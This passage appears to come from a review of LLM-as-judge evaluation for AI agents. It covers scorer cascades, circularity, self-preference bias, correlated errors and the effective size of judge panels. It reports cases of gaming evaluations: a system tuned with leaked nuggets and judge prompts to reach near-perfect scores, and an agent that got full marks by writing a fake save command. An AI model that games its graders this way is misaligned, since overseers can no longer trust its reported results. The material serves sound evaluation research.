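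With this approach, most of the scoring takes little compute and is repeatable, and the judge can make errors only on the cases sent to it. The approach fails when the program gives a definite but wrong score, because the case never reaches the judge. A crash in the scoring code can have the same effect if the software records it as a failed run. Ishmam and Marino's scorers raise an error in that situation instead of silently giving a zero.

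A program that can return only "pass" or "fail" leaves no undecided cases for the judge. If the judge sees only the runs that the program passed, and can reject them, the cascade is the same as requiring a pass from both. If the judge sees only the runs that the program failed, and can overturn those failures, it is the same as accepting a pass from either. In the worked example, the judge would read about 200 runs in the first arrangement and 800 in the second. Both cost less than judging all 1,000, but the team never learns how the judge would have graded the rest.

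*OmniStepBench* reverses the order for tasks that involve a judge. The judge grades first, and fixed rules then flag runs that received a positive score but show little evidence of work, such as tool calls or written files. A second judge from another model family reviews the flagged runs with the full transcript and files. If it finds the score unsupported, the score becomes zero, including any points from programmatic checks.

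The rules flagged 182 of 4,096 scores, and the second judge upheld only 39 of them. In one run whose score it rejected, the agent had to save an answer to a file. The agent wrote text that resembled a save command but never executed one. The answer in that text was correct, and the first judge gave full marks although the file did not exist. In another run, the agent said a table contained no anomalies. The first judge mistook the reference answer in its rubric for the agent's reply and marked the run correct.

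Human experts also scored a sample of 100 runs. The average difference from their scores was 0.098 for the first judge and 0.049 after the second judge's corrections. The improvement is large but could come from as few as five runs, since changing one score by a full point moves the average by 0.01. The second judge reviews only positive scores, so it can remove a false pass but can't restore credit that the first judge wrongly withheld.

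### A program, a second opinion and a human ruling

For the data and analysis tasks in *DISCERN*, a program first grades the agent's output by comparing it with a reference solution under the task's stored rubric. An independent LLM verifier then grades the output again from the same material. When the two grades differ, a person examines the evidence and makes the final decision, which Huang and colleagues log.

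The person also checks the verifier's stated reason against the text of the rubric. Huang and colleagues require this because a verifier's reason can include requirements that are not in the rubric. In the refund case, a verifier might fail a run because the agent did not apologise for the delay, which the rubric does not require. The person should uphold the pass. If the shop decides that an apology matters, it should change the rubric and grade every run again, since applying the new requirement only to the runs the verifier flagged would be unfair.

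In the worked example, this rule does better than any of the automatic ones because people resolve each disagreement on its merits. It is also the most expensive, because people review about 269 of the 1,000 runs. Like requiring both to pass, it misses failures that the program and the verifier both wrongly pass, since no person reviews those runs. When the errors overlap, 32 failures get through this way.

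Some faults occur outside the grading step that a verifier repeats. In *DISCERN*, the software that converts grades into scores treated 34 analysis tasks with planted problems as clean because a label was missing. Huang and colleagues found the fault when they compared the final scores with the records for each task. Correcting it changed 70 task scores and 23 of 48 averages, but none of the underlying grades.

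Ishmam and Marino use a model to test their scoring programs before anyone relies on them. They scored 768 runs by a strong agent with both the programs and GPT-5.1, and the two disagreed on only one run, for 99.87% agreement. But GPT-5.1 judged 757 of the runs successful, so a program that passed every run would have agreed with it on 98.6%. With only 11 failures in the sample, the comparison provides little evidence about whether the programs catch bad runs.

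Their tests with prepared answers are more informative. LLM agents drafted each scoring rule along with three correct answers in different wordings and three plausible wrong ones. A second agent tried to write answers that the rule would wrongly accept or reject, and the authors reviewed every case it flagged. Each program also had to reject the correct answers to other tasks. This process exposed five errors in the answer key and showed which two goals needed a judge.

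The judge was not always right either. One task asked for the confirmation codes of three orders. The judge rejected a test answer that listed all three codes in a different sequence because it assumed that the sequence mattered, but a human reviewer disagreed. If GPT-5.1 had been the final authority on the programs, a correct program could have looked faulty.

### What to report

A combined score is hard to interpret without the scores that went into it. For the refund agent, a useful report would give the share of runs with the right payment, the share with an honest explanation and the share with both. The average tone score could appear beside them without affecting the verdict. The report should also state the combination rule, including any weights and cut-offs, and how it counts runs that no scorer could settle. The designers should fix all of this before they see the results, as *OmniStepBench*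 does with its weights, so that they can't choose values that favour a particular agent.

Teams should break down the disagreement rate by direction, because a run that the program passes and the judge fails points to different faults from one that the program fails and the judge passes. A team that saves money by showing the judge only some runs can still estimate the rate and its breakdown by also sending the judge a random sample of the rest.

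A low disagreement rate can mean that the two scorers make the same mistakes. In the worked example, they disagree on 27% of runs when their errors are independent, but on only 21% when the judge also passes every run that the rules wrongly pass. To find these shared mistakes, people also need to check a random sample of the runs on which the scorers agree, especially those that both passed.

Readers also need to know who ruled on the disagreements, whether those people had seen the scorers' verdicts, and how often they sided with each scorer. Huang and colleagues list 37 human rulings for GLM-5.3 and 30 for GPT-6 Astra, two of which concerned whether a task should count. Such counts show how much of a model's score depended on human decisions, but the direction of the rulings matters as much. Thirty rulings that all raised one model's score would affect a ranking far more than thirty that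 mostly confirmed the program's grades. The report should also list missing checks. In one group of *DISCERN* tasks, 10 of the 72 results had a program's grade but no verifier's grade, so nobody could have noticed a disagreement.

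## Circularity: models as the standard for other models

Two scorers may make the same mistake by coincidence, but circularity makes shared mistakes likely because of how the models are used. Because it can come from the judge, the agent's training, the tests or the labels used to check the judge, a team can create it without noticing.

### Five forms of circularity

The simplest form of circularity is a model grading its own output. In half the runs in Im's customer-service study, GPT-4.1 mini was both the agent's model and the judge.

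A judge can also grade a system that its own verdicts helped to build. A developer might train the refund agent on runs the judge passed, or have the agent draft ten replies and send the one the judge scores highest. The judge's later scores partly measure how closely the agent has been fitted to that judge. *Preference Leakage* (2025) examines a less visible case, in which one model writes the data that trains another. In its experiments, judges favoured the trained model when the judge was the same model that wrote the data, when one of those two models was derived from the other, or when both belonged to the same family.

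A judge model may treat its own answers as the correct ones. Suppose an agent answers 100 yes-or-no questions, and the judge's own answers are right on 90 of them. An agent that gets all 100 right will score 90%, because the judge will mark ten of its answers wrong, while an agent that gives the same answers as the judge will score 100% with only 90 right. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (Dietz, Zendel and colleagues, 2025) quotes a warning from the search researcher Ian Soboroff that this practice amounts to "setting that LLM as a ceiling on performance". Tests on existing systems may not reveal the ceiling, because a judge can rank weaker systems correctly and still underrate one more knowledgeable than itself.

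A model may have written the tests, the rubric, the reference answer or the simulated user's lines. Dietz and colleagues describe Valence, a workplace-coaching company that tests new prompts and settings on users simulated by a language model and uses another LLM component to score the conversations. Valence found that its automatic scores overstated effectiveness compared with human assessments. It now uses separate models for generation and scoring and calibrates the scores against human labels. In the refund case, a simulated customer built on the agent's own model might accept a confusing explanation that a real customer would question.

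Finally, one judge may be used to validate another, as in *CLASHarness*, where the three models may have agreed because they were all right or because they made the same mistakes. Judges are more typically tested against human judgments, according to *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (2026). *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) introduces SAGE, a set of tests for judges that needs no human annotation, but still supports it partly by showing that its results align with those of established labelled benchmarks.

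These forms of circularity can reinforce one another. Dietz and colleagues list fourteen recurring problems, or "tropes", in the use of LLMs to evaluate search systems. In one, an evaluator's labels train a search system whose output then trains the next evaluator, so small biases grow with each round. Comparing each evaluator's labels with a fixed set of human labels would show a steady fall in agreement.

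Human review does not always remove this circularity. People who see a model's label before forming their own view tend to accept it, even when it is wrong, which is called the "rubber-stamp effect". Dietz and colleagues suggest planting wrong labels among the model's own to test whether reviewers catch them.

### Fixed rules can inherit the problem

Replacing the judge with a program does not help if the program's criterion came from the same model. If a model misreads the ambiguous final-sale clause and writes an answer key with a refund of $160 instead of the correct $100, a database comparison will pass every agent that makes the same mistake and fail every agent that pays $100, with the same result each time it is run.

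This circularity can arise without a language model. BM25 is a standard formula that ranks documents by how well their words match a query. Dietz and colleagues point out that if BM25's top ten documents defined what counts as relevant, BM25 would achieve perfect precision on its first ten results. That score would not be evidence that BM25 is a good search engine.

A deterministic scorer avoids circularity only if its criterion comes from an independent source, such as the person who wrote the shop's policy or a mathematical fact. A model can still help to write the test. Canva, a design-software company, has a language model invent a document and queries that a user might type to find it again. The right answer is known from the start because the model wrote each query for a particular document. Canva bases the documents and queries on anonymised statistics from real use, uses no LLM in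 its search system, and checks the results in later experiments with real users. The same test would be weaker for a search system built on the model that wrote the queries.

### A search system that contains its evaluator

Dietz and colleagues measured how much less trustworthy an evaluator becomes when the systems it evaluates start using it. They took results that research teams had submitted in 2024 to TREC, an annual evaluation campaign for search systems. Human assessors had labeled these results for relevance, and so had UMBRELA, a program that prompts an LLM to grade how relevant a document is to a query.

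They scored the 60 best submissions with each set of labels using NDCG, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a system places the most relevant documents near the top. Switching from human labels to UMBRELA's changed which of two systems scored higher in about 8% of pairs. Kendall's tau, the share of pairs in the same order in both rankings minus the share in opposite orders, was 0.84.

Dietz and colleagues then re-sorted every submission by UMBRELA's grades, using the original scores only to break ties. The re-sorting improved the results under human labels, so a developer has good reason to put such an evaluator inside a search system. But UMBRELA was a worse judge of the re-sorted systems. Of the 1,770 pairs that 60 systems form, it now disagreed with people on almost 320 (18%), up from roughly 140, and tau fell to 0.63. Twelve systems scored above 0.95 with UMBRELA's labels, which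 would suggest almost perfect search, but only 0.68 to 0.72 with human labels.

This is an extreme case, because the same labels sorted the results and later scored them. Re-sorting may also have made the systems more alike, so even two good evaluators would find it harder to agree on their order. That could explain part of the rise from 8% to 18%, but not scores of 0.95 for systems that people scored at about 0.7.

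Tau fell further, to 0.44, when Dietz and colleagues compared only the top 20 re-sorted systems. Most of that drop probably isn't due to circularity. The best systems are close together, which makes them hard to rank. An earlier analysis by Clarke and Dietz, summarised in *DoGMaTiQ* (Li, Walden and colleagues, 2026), found a tau of only 0.51 for the top 20 systems before any re-sorting.

The original submissions also include a case that was not simulated, in which one team had built an LLM evaluator into its system. The system scored 0.81 with UMBRELA's labels and 0.63 with human labels.

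### Self-preference and deserved preference

A judge may favour its own text because that text is better. The early evidence did not separate this from bias. In 2024, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported that models preferred their own news summaries, and that models better at recognising their own writing preferred it more strongly. Wataoka and colleagues suggested the same year that judges favour text that is predictable to them, whether or not they wrote it.

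Later studies needed an independent measure of quality. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) takes the score a judge gives its own answer and subtracts a "gold" judgment of that answer, so only the excess counts as self-preference. The gold judgments came from a panel of three other models, so this test of circularity also relied on models as its standard.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, found another confounder. A judge that got a question wrong is probably uncertain which answer is right, so it may choose its own wrong answer more or less at random. Their control replaces the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and keeps the better competing answer. Self-preference is how much more likely the judge is to vote for its own wrong answer than for the other model's.

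These four results show how much the control can change:

| Judge and task | Vote for own worse answer | Excess over another model's worse answer | Questions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4, news summaries (XSUM) | 47.2% | −22.8 points | 104 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, mathematics | 32.9% | −4.7 points | 129 |
| Qwen2.5 72B, mathematics | 54.1% | +20.0 points | 20 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, multiple-choice knowledge | 65.4% | +23.3 points | 58 |

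The control reversed GPT-4's apparent self-preference on news summaries, one of the tasks behind the 2024 finding. Across 37,448 comparisons, it accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference. The rest was concentrated in particular models and tasks, and larger models still tended to show more of it.

The 89.6% figure concerns why the judge chose a worse answer, and the choice was wrong whatever the reason, so it should not reassure anyone who uses a model to grade itself. A judge that is uncertain on the same tasks the agent fails will produce false passes even without favouritism. The control may also hide some favouritism. Roytburg and colleagues matched the substitute answers by whether they were right or wrong, so some could come from the judge's own model family. Subtracting the results for those answers would remove any favouritism the judge shows toward related models.

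Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested judges on criteria that a program can verify. They measured how often a judge wrongly passed a criterion that its own output had failed, and divided this rate by the judge's rate for output from other model families. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. On LiveCodeBench, where each criterion was a unit test that the code should pass, eight of twelve judges had a ratio clearly above 1. GPT-5's ratio was 20, although it was also the most accurate judge, with 97% of its verdicts correct.

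A judge can have a high ratio but make few mistakes if it rarely errs on other models' work. For example, a judge that wrongly passes 1% of other models' failures and 20% of its own has a ratio of 20. The tests that GPT-5's code fails may also be the hardest for GPT-5 to judge. However, Pombal and colleagues report that self-preference remained after they controlled for difficulty and the judge's quality. On IFEval, which checks simple instructions such as "no commas", eleven of the twelve judges had ratios above 1, but only two of the results were statistically significant.

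Pombal and colleagues also studied HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by people, and found that self-preference shifted models' scores by up to 10 points. Criteria about communication or emergency referrals were more vulnerable to it than those about accuracy. Without a program to supply the right verdicts, they used the majority vote of five LLM judges as the reference. Each judge family had a member on that panel, which they acknowledge makes the bias look smaller than it is.

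A judge's belief about who wrote a text can affect its ratings even when the text gives no clue to the author. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026), ten models each repeatedly chose 20 story elements from a common list of 200, then rated one another's choices and their own from 1 to 7. The wording of the list was fixed, so no model could recognise its own style. Seven of the ten rated their own choices higher on average. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, at 1.09 points, but nearly every other judge also rated Kimi K2.6's choices among the best.

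After controlling for quality and each judge's severity, and excluding two judges that barely varied their scores, Chae and colleagues found an average self-preference of 0.003 points, though individual judges differed considerably. They then labeled selections as either "your own selection" or the work of "another language model". Identical selections averaged about 4.9 when labeled as the judge's own and 4.5 when labeled as another model's, regardless of their actual source. All ten judges gave higher scores to selections labeled as their own.

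The test supports an easy precaution, which is to remove model names and phrases such as "your previous answer" from a transcript before a judge reads it. Because the test removed writing style on purpose, it does not show that self-preference disappears when judges read ordinary text.

### The argument that calibration cannot help

Romanchuk and Bondar (2026), in *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures*, argue that measuring a judge's errors and correcting for them cannot work as a response to these biases. Their argument is philosophical and concerns what entitles a system to treat a statement as established.

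They call this entitlement warrant. A statement P has warrant if admissible inference rules I connect it to observations O, written warrant(P) = ⟨O, I⟩. A step adds warrant only if it brings in a new observation or a new, externally validated rule, such as a mathematical derivation. Better reasoning from the same observations does not add warrant. "Semantic laundering" happens when a weakly supported statement gains a higher status by passing through a tool call or another model, without any step that adds warrant.

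The argument has three premises:

1. The system treats the agent's statements and the results of its tool calls as the same type of thing.
2. It accepts every tool result as an observation, whatever kind of tool produced it.
3. It decides whether to assert, qualify or reject a statement, and text from a language model can influence that decision.

Suppose the refund agent outputs the claim that the policy allows the full $160. The agent then calls a "policy expert" tool, which is a second language model, and the tool returns a reply confirming the claim. Under the second premise, the reply counts as an observation, and under the third, it can raise the status of the agent's claim. But under the first premise, the reply is just another statement, and neither model has consulted a new source. Romanchuk and Bondar conclude that circular justification is inevitable in any system that fits the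 premises.

The paper applies the same reasoning to LLM judges. A judge's verdict is also a statement, so approval from a judge that shares the agent's assumptions gives no additional reason to believe the work is correct. Using a stronger model doesn't change this, because it still produces statements rather than observations. According to the paper, calibrating the judge doesn't change it either.

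The proof establishes less than this. It concludes that two statements come from the same process because they are of the same type, which does not follow. A second witness to an accident gives the same type of statement as the first, but adds evidence if they saw it from another window. Whether two models make errors on the same cases is an empirical question that the proof does not address. Romanchuk and Bondar also limit the theorem to systems that do not distinguish between kinds of tools, and offer no separate proof of the claim about calibration.

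### Easier checks, outside evidence and known error rates

One reply is that checking can be easier than producing. Someone who cannot factor a large number can still check two proposed factors by multiplying them. This fits Romanchuk and Bondar's definition, since multiplication is a validated rule. But a program can do the multiplication, and evaluators usually use LLM judges for tasks that have no such procedure.

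A model's ability to judge these tasks seems to depend on its ability to do them. Chehbouni and colleagues argue that a model's performance on a task may affect its validity as a judge of that task. Several studies reviewed by Roytburg and colleagues found that models that do a task more accurately also judge it more accurately. Checking may still be easier on average than doing the task, as GPT-5's 97% accuracy on LiveCodeBench suggests. But the advantage shrinks on the items the model gets wrong, which are the ones that matter when it grades its own work.

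The second reply, that a judge may have outside evidence, is the stronger objection to the argument. Romanchuk and Bondar sort tools into observers such as database queries, computations such as sorting, and generators such as language models. They accept the output of the first two as observations. A judge that reads the shop's payment record therefore has evidence that the agent's reply could not supply, and its verdict can add warrant by their own definition. Experiments by Kumar and colleagues support this, since judges did much better with the source document than without it.

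A judge with evidence can still reach the wrong verdict. The judge in Ye and colleagues' study had the rules and the tool calls but missed violations. This fits Romanchuk and Bondar's more modest principle that interpretation does not automatically preserve warrant. The evidence also has to come from the environment, because a judge that reads only the agent's summary of the payment record is again relying on a generator.

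The third reply is that people can measure a judge's error rates. In the invented table of 100 refund runs, 80% of all runs succeeded, compared with 87% of the runs the judge passed. A pass was therefore some evidence of success, and people can use the experts' labels to measure how strong that evidence was. Doctors use imperfect tests in the same way, without needing to know why a test is sometimes wrong. Romanchuk and Bondar might object that they exclude "stochastic generation" from their validated rules, but here the experts have validated the relation between the judge's verdicts and success.

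The rates measured for a judge apply only to agents like those in the sample. In the TREC experiment, people and UMBRELA disagreed on 8% of pairs before the systems started using UMBRELA and on 18% afterwards. A team that trains its agent against a judge would have to measure the judge again after training, with labels from people who have not seen the judge's verdicts.

Calibration can help, but agreement among models cannot replace an observation, a validated rule or an independent label. Evaluators still have to decide where in the process to bring in that outside input.

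### Facts that people write and models look for

One option is to have people decide what a good answer must contain and have a model check only whether it is there. Researchers call each required piece of information a nugget and often write it as a question with acceptable answers. For the refund agent's final message, one nugget might be "How much will the customer receive?" with the answer "$100". Another would require the message to say that the shop will not refund the shoes. A nugget can also describe something the message should avoid, such as a promise of $160.

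*Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Dietz, 2026) describes a process in which experts first highlight passages or write notes on what matters in anonymised answers. A model then turns each note into a clearly worded question and shows which answers would match it, so the expert can revise a question that is too broad or too narrow. This order is meant to prevent rubber-stamping. Dietz warns that letting the model propose nuggets itself "significantly weakens the guardrail against circularity".

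The University of New Hampshire's *Which LLM-as-a-Judge Should I (Not) Adopt?*, a web page for developers, takes the same position more bluntly: "You cannot prompt your way out of this!" It describes nuggets as an effective safeguard, assuming AI has not generated them.

Having people write the nuggets is not enough to protect an evaluation if the nuggets leak. In *Insider Knowledge*, Dietz, Li and colleagues (2026) built a report-writing system called Crucible to measure how much a system could gain from knowing an evaluation's secrets. They tested it on 19 report requests from TREC, for which people had written all the nuggets without LLM help. The automatic judge checked which nuggets each report covered and whether its citations supported its sentences.

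When the researchers gave Crucible the exact nuggets, the share it covered rose by 44% to 59%. When they also let it filter its sentences with the judge's own prompts, it scored 0.97 to 0.99 on all the measures. Nobody had assessed whether readers found the reports that much better. The researchers informally compared two reports and disagreed about which contained more relevant facts, though one researcher considered the filtered report's citations more faithful.

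A system might get part of this advantage without a leak, by guessing the questions. Crucible's own list of questions for a report on lawsuits against Bayer included one of the human-written questions, about how much a court had ordered Bayer to pay a particular plaintiff. Guessing what readers want to know is part of writing a good report, so a correct guess is not cheating, but it is a problem when it raises the score more than it improves the report.

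Later TREC results show how a circular check can stop distinguishing between systems. Filtering with the judge's citation prompt raised automatic citation scores from 0.83 to 0.99, and the filtered variants all scored between 0.97 and 0.99. Human assessors in a separate TREC task still found differences between methods, with citation scores ranging from 0.59 to 0.80, though the two sets of scores are not directly comparable because the tasks differed.

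### Facts that a model writes

Writing nuggets by hand is slow because assessors have to read many documents on each topic. Li, Dietz and colleagues tested whether a model could do it. Their pipeline, DoGMaTiQ, uses Claude 3.5 Sonnet to summarise each retrieved document and write questions that the document answers. It then merges duplicate questions and keeps the best 20 for each topic. The program that selects them was trained on human-written examples, so some human judgment remains.

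The pipeline's nuggets ranked 59 systems in much the same order as human-written nuggets did when the same automatic judge matched both sets to the reports, with a tau of 0.73. A harder test compared the rankings with one in which people had both written the nuggets and matched them:

| How the ranking was made | Tau with the fully human ranking |
|---|---:|
| Human-written nuggets, automatic matching | 0.578 |
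| Claude-written nuggets, automatic matching | 0.505 |
| Llama-written nuggets, automatic matching | 0.505 |

Having a model write the nuggets lowered tau by 0.07. Automatic matching seems to account for more of the difference from the human ranking, even though it is the part that Dietz considers safe to give to a model.

The figures for Claude and Llama are equal, but Claude's nuggets did better on a version of tau that gives more weight to the leading systems. Ten of the 59 systems used Crucible with a Llama model, and Llama-written nuggets gave them highly inflated scores, while Claude-written nuggets did not. Li and colleagues attribute the lack of inflation to the use of a different model family and of nuggets based on source documents.

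Their evidence supports the first feature better than the second. The Llama version of the pipeline also based its nuggets on source documents, but it still inflated the scores of Llama-based systems. Claude may also have written better nuggets, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the model family. Li and colleagues expect Claude-written nuggets to inflate the scores of systems built on Claude, and they present the method as a complement to human work.

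This leaves little conflict with Dietz's position. Model-written nuggets can be useful when the evaluator knows which models the agents use and can choose a different one to write them. The organizers of a public benchmark can't control which models entrants use, and using a different model family helps only to the extent that its models make different mistakes.

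## Whether different models make the same mistakes

Researchers have measured how much the mistakes of hundreds of models overlap, mostly on short questions with known answers. How often two models agree is a poor measure of this overlap.

### Measuring shared errors

Two accurate models agree mainly because both are right. If each is right on 90% of questions and their errors are independent, both are right on 81% of questions, so they agree on at least that many.

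*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by looking only at questions that both models get wrong and counting how often their answers match. On a question with four options, two models that each picked a wrong option at random would match one time in three.

A second measure uses all the questions. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, call it CAPA, for chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement. It uses the formula for Cohen's kappa, κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected), but calculates the expected agreement from the models' accuracies. For two models with accuracies a₁ and a₂ and questions with m options,

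expected = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) / (m − 1)

The first term is the chance that both models are right, and the second is the chance that both choose the same wrong option. A κ of 0 means the models agree as often as independent models with the same accuracies would. The formula above treats every answer as certain, while the full version uses the probability a model gives to each option, so a near tie doesn't count as a firm choice.

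In this invented example, two pairs of models answer 100 four-option questions:

| | Pair A | Pair B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Accuracy of each model | 90% | 80% |
| Both right | 81 | 72 |
| One right, one wrong | 18 | 16 |
| Both wrong, different answers | 1 | 3 |
| Both wrong, same answer | 0 | 9 |
| Raw agreement | 81% | 81% |
| Expected agreement | 81.3% | 65.3% |
| κ | −0.02 | 0.45 |

Both pairs have a raw agreement of 0.81, but the models in Pair A behave as if they were independent, while those in Pair B share many errors. For Pair B, κ is (0.81 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or 0.45, and the models give the same wrong answer to 9 of the 12 questions that both get wrong.

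Kim and colleagues' measure doesn't work for pass/fail verdicts. There is only one wrong verdict on each run, so two judges that are both wrong always match. What varies is how often they are wrong about the same runs. Studies of judges usually report this as the correlation between errors, φ, which they calculate by marking each verdict 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right. For two judges with the same error rate e,

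φ = (share of items both get wrong − e²) / (e(1 − e))

In Pair B, each model gets 20% of questions wrong and both get the same 12% wrong, so φ = (0.12 − 0.04) / 0.16 = 0.5. In Pair A, φ is 0.

### Overlap across hundreds of models

Kim and colleagues compared the published answers of 71 models on Stanford's Helm leaderboard and 349 on one run by Hugging Face, a site that hosts open models. When two models on Helm were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% by chance. On Hugging Face, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Every pair of models on Hugging Face and 97.5% of pairs on Helm shared wrong answers more often than chance would predict.

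In a third dataset, the task is closer to a judge's. Twenty models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and Kim and colleagues compared the ratings with their own hand labels. The models' deviations from the human ratings correlated at about 0.65, even for models from different companies. People also disagree about such ratings, so some of the deviations may be reasonable differences of opinion.

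Models from the same company matched on wrong answers slightly more often, by about 7 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2 points on Helm. On Helm, a model that was one standard deviation more accurate also matched other models' wrong answers about 5 points more often, and the effect was stronger when both models were accurate. Some of this effect may come from the questions, since the few that accurate models still miss are more likely to have a tempting wrong option or a faulty answer key.

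Models from different companies can also make almost the same mistakes. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement linking the two. Using one to judge the other would have provided almost no independence.

Kim and colleagues tested how this affects scores by using the answers of each provider's most accurate model as the answer key. Every judge overrated models weaker than itself by accepting wrong answers that matched its own. The inflation was often larger for models from the judge's own provider. Judges underrated stronger models, as expected from the ceiling described earlier.

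Goel and colleagues gave 39 models 8,707 hard questions in two forms, multiple choice and free text. They used the multiple-choice answers to measure how similar each model was to each of nine judges. The judges then marked the free-text answers right or wrong without seeing the correct answers.

Qwen2.5-72B, acting as judge, ranked the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B above Llama-3.1-70B, marking 71% of its answers correct compared with 67% of Llama's. On the multiple-choice version, Llama scored higher, 51% to 41%.

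All nine judges gave higher scores to models that were more similar to them. Accurate models tend to resemble an accurate judge, so Goel and colleagues also controlled for accuracy. The correlation between similarity and score still ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 across the judges. It was lowest for Llama-3.3-70B and highest for three judges with 8 to 27 billion parameters, so stronger judges may be less affected. All nine were open models with at most 72 billion parameters, and none had a reference answer or other evidence to check against.

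Similarity in that experiment was based on the models' answers, so the bias is not limited to models from the same developer. The common precaution of leaving the judge's own model out of a leaderboard doesn't remove it. Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes became more alike as models became more capable.

### A different kind of judge, wrong in the same places

The typed decision models described earlier return a probability for each allowed answer and write no explanation. They work so differently from LLMs that they might make different mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested this with two such systems, Jev and Perplexity's Decider, and three inexpensive LLM judges from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. All five judged 5,003 pairs of a text and a criterion from seven public benchmarks with human labels.

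Rao and Callison-Burch took Jev's most confident errors, 12 from each of seven sets of items graded on a scale, and checked how the LLM judges had graded the same items. The LLM judges had given the same wrong answer as Jev in 242 of 252 verdicts, or 96.0%. Judges that share a tendency, such as grading too harshly, would often match anyway, so Rao and Callison-Burch compared this with each LLM judge's rate of giving that wrong answer on other items with the same criterion and human label. That baseline was 50.3%. For the Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. Replacing the LLM judges with more expensive models from the same companies barely changed the match rate for Jev (94.8%) and lowered it somewhat for the Decider (79.8%).

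The human labels weaken this finding. Several people had rated the items behind 72 of Jev's 84 confident errors, and they disagreed with one another on 62 of those. When raters disagree, five judges that all pick the "wrong" level may be matching the minority of raters. The raters also worked from each benchmark's own instructions, while the judges were given rewritten criteria that may have left out some of the raters' conventions. That could make every judge err in the same direction even if the models share no flaw. Training may also contribute to the shared errors, since the Decider's published training code uses a sibling of the OpenAI judge to label some of its examples.

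Combining the judges did little to improve accuracy. When Rao and Callison-Burch pooled verdicts by vote, the typical combination was never significantly more accurate than the best single judge. Another method used a decision model for the cases it classified with high confidence and an inexpensive LLM judge for the rest. This cut costs but gained at most 2.7 points over the best single judge, even with the confidence cut-off chosen in hindsight. The longest text in the seven graded sets was 1,114 words, far shorter than most agent transcripts.

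### What a panel's votes are worth

The case for panels goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, who showed in 1785 that if voters decide independently and each is right more often than not, a larger jury is more likely to reach the right verdict. A simple formula shows how much of that advantage remains when voters tend to make the same errors.

Suppose a panel has k judges, each with error rate e, and every pair has an error correlation of φ. A single judge's error, marked 0 or 1, has variance v = e(1 − e). The variance of the panel's average error is the sum of k variances and k(k − 1) covariances, divided by k²:

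variance = [kv + k(k − 1)φv] / k² = v[1 + (k − 1)φ] / k

For n independent judges, the variance would be v/n. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent judges whose average would be equally noisy:

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

This is the panel's effective number of votes. It equals k when φ is 0 and 1 when φ is 1. As the panel grows, it approaches 1/φ, so a correlation of 0.4 limits any panel to 2.5 effective votes.

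*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied this formula to nine judges from seven model families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the main test, MNLI, a judge reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The reference label for each item was the majority answer from a hundred people. The average error correlation was 0.391, which gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18 effective votes.

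Kohli repeated the test on two similar datasets and on RewardBench, where the judge chooses the better of two replies. The last column shows how accurate the panel would have been if its members had kept their individual error rates but made their mistakes independently.

| Test (1,000 items each) | Average φ | Effective votes | Panel | Best single judge | Panel if independent |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
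| MNLI | 0.391 | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 0.354 | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 0.328 | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 0.440 | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The panel beat its best member only on MNLI, by 0.2 points, which is within the noise. Five judges supplied 1.96 effective votes on average, and the other four added about 0.2. Asking the judges to reason before answering raised the correlation to 0.456. Weighting the votes by each judge's accuracy, or using a statistical method that estimates each judge's errors, closed at most 11% of the gap between the actual panel and an independent one.

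On MNLI, all nine judges gave the same answer for 319 items, and that answer was right for 290 of them (90.9%). If the judges had been independent, a unanimous verdict would almost never have been wrong. On the other 681 items, the majority was right 63.1% of the time, so a team could reasonably have people check the split verdicts first. But if it never checked the unanimous ones, it would miss 29 errors in every thousand items.

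Asking one judge several times adds even less. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) sampled repeated verdicts from the same model on LLMBar, a set of deliberately misleading comparisons. For the Qwen3 models, the error correlation between samples was at least 0.94, so five votes were worth about 1.05 independent votes. The smallest model's accuracy rose only from 46.3% with one vote to 48.2% with five. For MiniMax models, the correlations were lower, around 0.66 to 0.71, so five votes were worth about 1.3 or 1.4. Panels of different models also did worse than they would have if their errors were independent.

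The number of effective votes measures redundancy and does not determine how accurate a panel is. Suppose three judges each err on 50 of 100 items, and each pair errs together on exactly 25, so every pairwise correlation is 0. If all three are wrong on the same 25 items and exactly one is wrong on each of the other 75, the majority is wrong on 25 items. If all three are right on the same 25 items and exactly two are wrong on each of the other 75, the majority is wrong on 75. The formula gives three effective votes in both cases.

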